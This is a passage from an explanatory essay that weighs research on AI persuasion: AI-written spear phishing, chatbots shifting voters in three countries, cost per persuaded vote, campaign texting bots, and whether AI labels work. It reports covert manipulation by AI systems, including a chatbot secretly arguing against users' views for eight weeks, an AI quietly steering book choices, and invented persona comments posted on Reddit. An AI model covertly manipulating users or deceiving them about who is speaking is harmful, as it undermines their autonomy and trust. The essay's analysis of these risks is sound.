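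Those percentages may not be rates of real clicks. In the group's earlier pilot study, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), volunteers ranked text messages that GPT-4 and human authors had personalised to them. If the larger study used a similar method, its participants knew they were looking at possible scams. Somebody who reads a text from the "payroll office" while getting off a bus might be more gullible than those participants, or more likely to ignore the message.

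*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that fully automated AI messages got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as messages written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% in a control group. The four groups had only 101 participants in total, or about 25 each, so the margin of error on the difference between the AI and the experts is nearly 30 points either way, and one of them could be much better than the other.

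Even if AI phishing only matched the success rate of human experts, it would still help a criminal, because the AI does the research as well as the writing. Heiding and colleagues found that their tool built accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases. If a human expert needs half an hour for each target, he can contact 16 people in an eight-hour day and, at a 54% success rate, deceive about nine. An automated system that contacts 1,000 people at the same success rate deceives 540. Spam filters and wary recipients would reduce both numbers, but the ratio between them comes from throughput, as did the AI's lead over champion debaters.

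Personal details seem to help more in scam messages than in political conversation. In the Brigham Young study, people were 2.3 times as likely to click on a message that mentioned a coworker as on one from a generic organisation. A scammer has to seem genuine in one short message, and can't rely on the target to mention where they work.

### Voters in three countries

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for leading candidates before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. The participants had agreed to take part and knew they were talking to an AI, so this was a laboratory-style experiment and did not test real campaigning.

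CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the American part of a study of persuasion by chatbots. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, typically for about six minutes. When the conversation was about policy, the chatbot for Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him.

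The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters shifted by up to 10 points, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). David Rand, a senior author, said that about one in ten participants in those two countries changed which candidate they would vote for, compared with one in 25 in the US. Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, which may be why they moved less. Rand also warned that voting intentions are different from votes.

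About a third of the effect remained a month later. A chatbot that talked to Trump supporters in early October would therefore have left them a little over one point closer to Harris when they voted. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, cites even this much persistence against the objection that such changes of mind are fleeting. It also notes that the chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing support. This may be partly because supporters were already near the top of the scale.

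Lin and colleagues found larger effects than political advertisements usually have, whereas Chen and colleagues found their chatbot slightly less persuasive than advertisements. Both results can be right. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to the chatbot or advertisements and asked about policies such as the minimum wage. Lin and colleagues asked about candidates, and advertisements may have little left to add about candidates by the end of a campaign.

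### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign cares less about the effect of one conversation than about how many votes it gets for its money. Chen and colleagues estimated this by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the chance that it changes their mind:

cost per vote = cost per person reached / effect.

For a chatbot's effect, the researchers used the 5-point rise in support for in-state tuition that remained five weeks after their immigration experiment. Their cost figures come partly from advertisements they ran themselves.

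| Method | Cost per person | Assumed effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, people recruited from a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with no payment | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The published version of the paper gives $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.

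AI looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect in real life, while an advertisement would keep 1%. In the experiments, the human video and the chatbot had about the same effect, but participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of its effect an advertisement would keep in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the 1% they used was the lowest.

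Some difference is reasonable, since a person typing replies must be paying some attention, but a hundred to one is extreme. If advertisements keep 14% of their effect, a vote costs $0.05 / 0.007, or about $7. If chatbots also keep only 14%, their cheapest vote costs about $340. Chen and colleagues are open about these assumptions, which they chose to avoid underestimating the threat from AI. But the comparison can't show that AI persuasion is cheaper, because the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured.

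The estimate of $53 per vote is also a little low, because it includes all 102 people who wrote at least one message to the chatbot, and 29 of them wrote only one. If only the other 73 had a real chance of changing their minds, each vote costs $74.

Advertisements are easier to expand, too. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. The survey site has only about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would win 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta offer to 130 million people, about half of American adults, might win 57,000 votes. That is one vote for every 2,300 people who see the offer, compared with one for every 2,000 who see the YouTube advertisement. Under these assumptions, the chatbot is a hundred times as effective with each person it talks to, but too few people who see the offer talk to it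 for it to win more votes per viewer.

### Getting people to listen

The political communication researcher Felix Simon argues against alarm because getting someone's attention is hard, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder. He accepts that AI can persuade people and that persuasion is now cheap to produce, but he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He expects the same difficulties to limit good uses as well as bad ones, so a health service that wants to use AI to persuade people to quit smoking will also struggle to find smokers willing to talk to it.

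Chen and colleagues ran a paid Meta advertisement offering people a dollar to discuss politics with an AI, and 73 of the 8,000 people who saw it (0.9%) agreed. The figure is now cited in connection with this argument, for example in Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly that AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you. The other 99% didn't necessarily refuse, since many of them probably scrolled past without reading the offer.

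For a rough idea of what this does to a persuasive effect, take the AI that beat champion debaters, whose average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. If 0.9% of the people invited have the conversation and nobody else changes, the average effect on everyone invited is

- straight afterwards: 0.009 × 12.9 = 0.12 points
- five to ten months later: 0.009 × 1.9 = 0.02 points.

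This estimate combines an American advertisement with a British experiment, and two messages take much less time than the 14 minutes that the British participants typically spent. It still shows why a more persuasive AI would not help much. Even an AI that moved everyone it talked to from 0 to 100 would shift the average by only 0.9 points. Doubling the share of people who reply would shift the average as much as doubling the AI's persuasiveness.

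Campaigns that used AI to text voters in 2026 got similar response rates. CBS News followed Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign sent 23,000 text messages from an AI. About 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with it. Vector Political, which runs such systems for Democrats, reported 35,000 conversations from over 3 million messages, or about 1.2%. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, said that between 10% and 20% of those who replied continued the conversation for at least an hour. He sells the service, so his figures deserve some caution, but an hour is far longer than a volunteer at the door can expect. One woman told the AI about her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before.

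Conversations like hers may be more useful to a campaign for learning about voters than for persuading them. Parsi's staff received every transcript and a score for how much each voter agreed with the candidate, and Parsi himself called people who disagreed with him. In a similar system by the company Convos.ai, the score runs from 0 for someone who despises the candidate to 100 for someone ready to work for them. Such scores measure support but don't identify the people a call would win over. A forecast that Anna will donate whether or not anyone calls her has the same limitation.

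The 2026 midterm elections showed no obvious sign that AI had changed many votes. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, researchers identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republicans, backed by more than $187 million. The Democrats won heavily, as many polls had predicted. Two candidates won even though AI-generated videos had shown them mocking the September 11 attacks and defacing a Bible. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mostly from within their own circles, so foreign governments also have difficulty finding an audience.

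The advertisements may still have gained the Republicans some votes, or lost them some by looking dishonest, but nobody knows what the result would have been without them. We can also learn little from them about persuasion by conversation, because they were videos and couldn't answer a voter's objections.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same lack of visible results. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, we should see it working, and since we don't, success in experiments evidently doesn't carry over to the real world. But an average effect of 0.12 points would be too small to see in an election result even if every conversation worked as well as in the laboratory, and campaigns were still experimenting with the technology in 2026. The lack of visible results is good evidence that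 AI persuasion has not transformed elections, but much weaker evidence that it fails on people who do listen.

### People who are already listening

The attention argument applies to a stranger who wants to start a conversation. It seems to fail for the companies that make chatbots, since hundreds of millions of people bring them questions every week. Instead of buying advertisements, such a company could have its AI occasionally slip an argument into an ordinary conversation, and many small nudges might add up.

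Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. He is one of the researchers behind the cost estimates. He randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
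- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about supporting the policy, answers shifted by 1 percentage point after the secret persuasion and 21 points after the open conversation.

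The true effect of the secret arguments may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. Either way, the experiment rules out an effect close to that of the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet gives the chatbot few chances to talk about economic policy.

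Repetition also has limits, because earlier nudges fade while new ones arrive. Suppose each week's conversation moves someone by *d* points, and a share *r* of any change survives from one week to the next. After *n* weeks the total is

total = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If nudges fade as fast as the effect in the immigration experiment did, *r* is about 0.89. Eight weeks of nudges then have 5.6 times the effect of a single nudge, and the total can never exceed 9.4 times, however long the nudges continue. If Kalla's 1 point built up in this way, continuing for years would raise it to about 1.7 points. The formula assumes that every nudge works equally well, but users might become easier to influence as they come to trust the AI over months, or harder if they notice a pattern.

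However, an effect of one percentage point, if real, could decide a close election. Among 100 million users, it would amount to a million people, about 17 times the 57,000 votes that Chen and colleagues expected from advertising to half of American adults, and it would cost the company almost nothing extra. The reply to Simon is therefore partly right, because a company that already has a large audience could have more influence with a very weak effect than a campaign could with a strong one.

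A company that secretly persuaded its users would also be taking a large risk. Kalla found the effect of secret persuasion through a randomized comparison of users, and a regulator with access to the company's systems could detect it the same way. The company's own staff could also reveal it. Researchers at the University of Zurich faced public anger and legal demands over about a thousand comments on one forum.

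A chatbot has better opportunities to influence what people buy than how they vote. Huxiu describes an experiment in which an AI quietly promoted one of two books, and 68% of people chose that one. If they would otherwise have split evenly, the AI changed the choice of 18 in every 100 people. Someone who asks for a recommendation has already raised the subject and often has no firm preference. They also decide within minutes, so the effect doesn't need to last. The same may be true of a voter who asks a chatbot about an obscure local election on the morning of the vote.

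Better models might increase all these effects, but perhaps not by much. According to Huxiu, the sociologist Robb Willer thinks that after thousands of years of practice, human persuaders are closer to the maximum possible influence over others than to the minimum.

### What labels do

Governments have mostly responded by requiring disclosure. The EU's AI Act includes rules on labelling AI-generated content, and several American bills would do the same. In 2026, most American states still did not require campaigns to tell voters they were texting with an AI, although Parsi's campaign told them at the start of each conversation.

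Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. They randomly labelled the arguments as written by an expert AI or by a human policy expert, or left them unlabelled. The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the argument was, or whether they meant to share it. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* adds that older people were slightly more sceptical of messages labelled as AI-written.

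Earlier research seems to disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people preferred vaccine messages that they thought came from a human authority. But these studies asked people what they thought of a message, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether it changed their opinion of the policy. People may think less of an argument because a machine wrote it and still take in its facts. This would fit a third experiment in the survey, in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

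An AI label may have more effect on whether people reply than on whether they are persuaded once they do. Everyone in these experiments had agreed to read the messages, whereas a voter who gets a text from an AI can delete it. If a label halved the number of people who reply, it would halve the campaign's influence even if the arguments were just as convincing. Parsi rang everyone who had expressed concern about his use of AI, so some voters do mind. Others may prefer a machine because they can be rude to it or stop replying without hurting anyone's feelings.

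Labeling text as AI-written would do more against lies about who is speaking than against ordinary arguments. The quality of an argument about the price of medicines doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a Reddit comment that begins with the writer's experience of rape depends on the writer having had that experience, and an honest label would have shown readers that it was invented.
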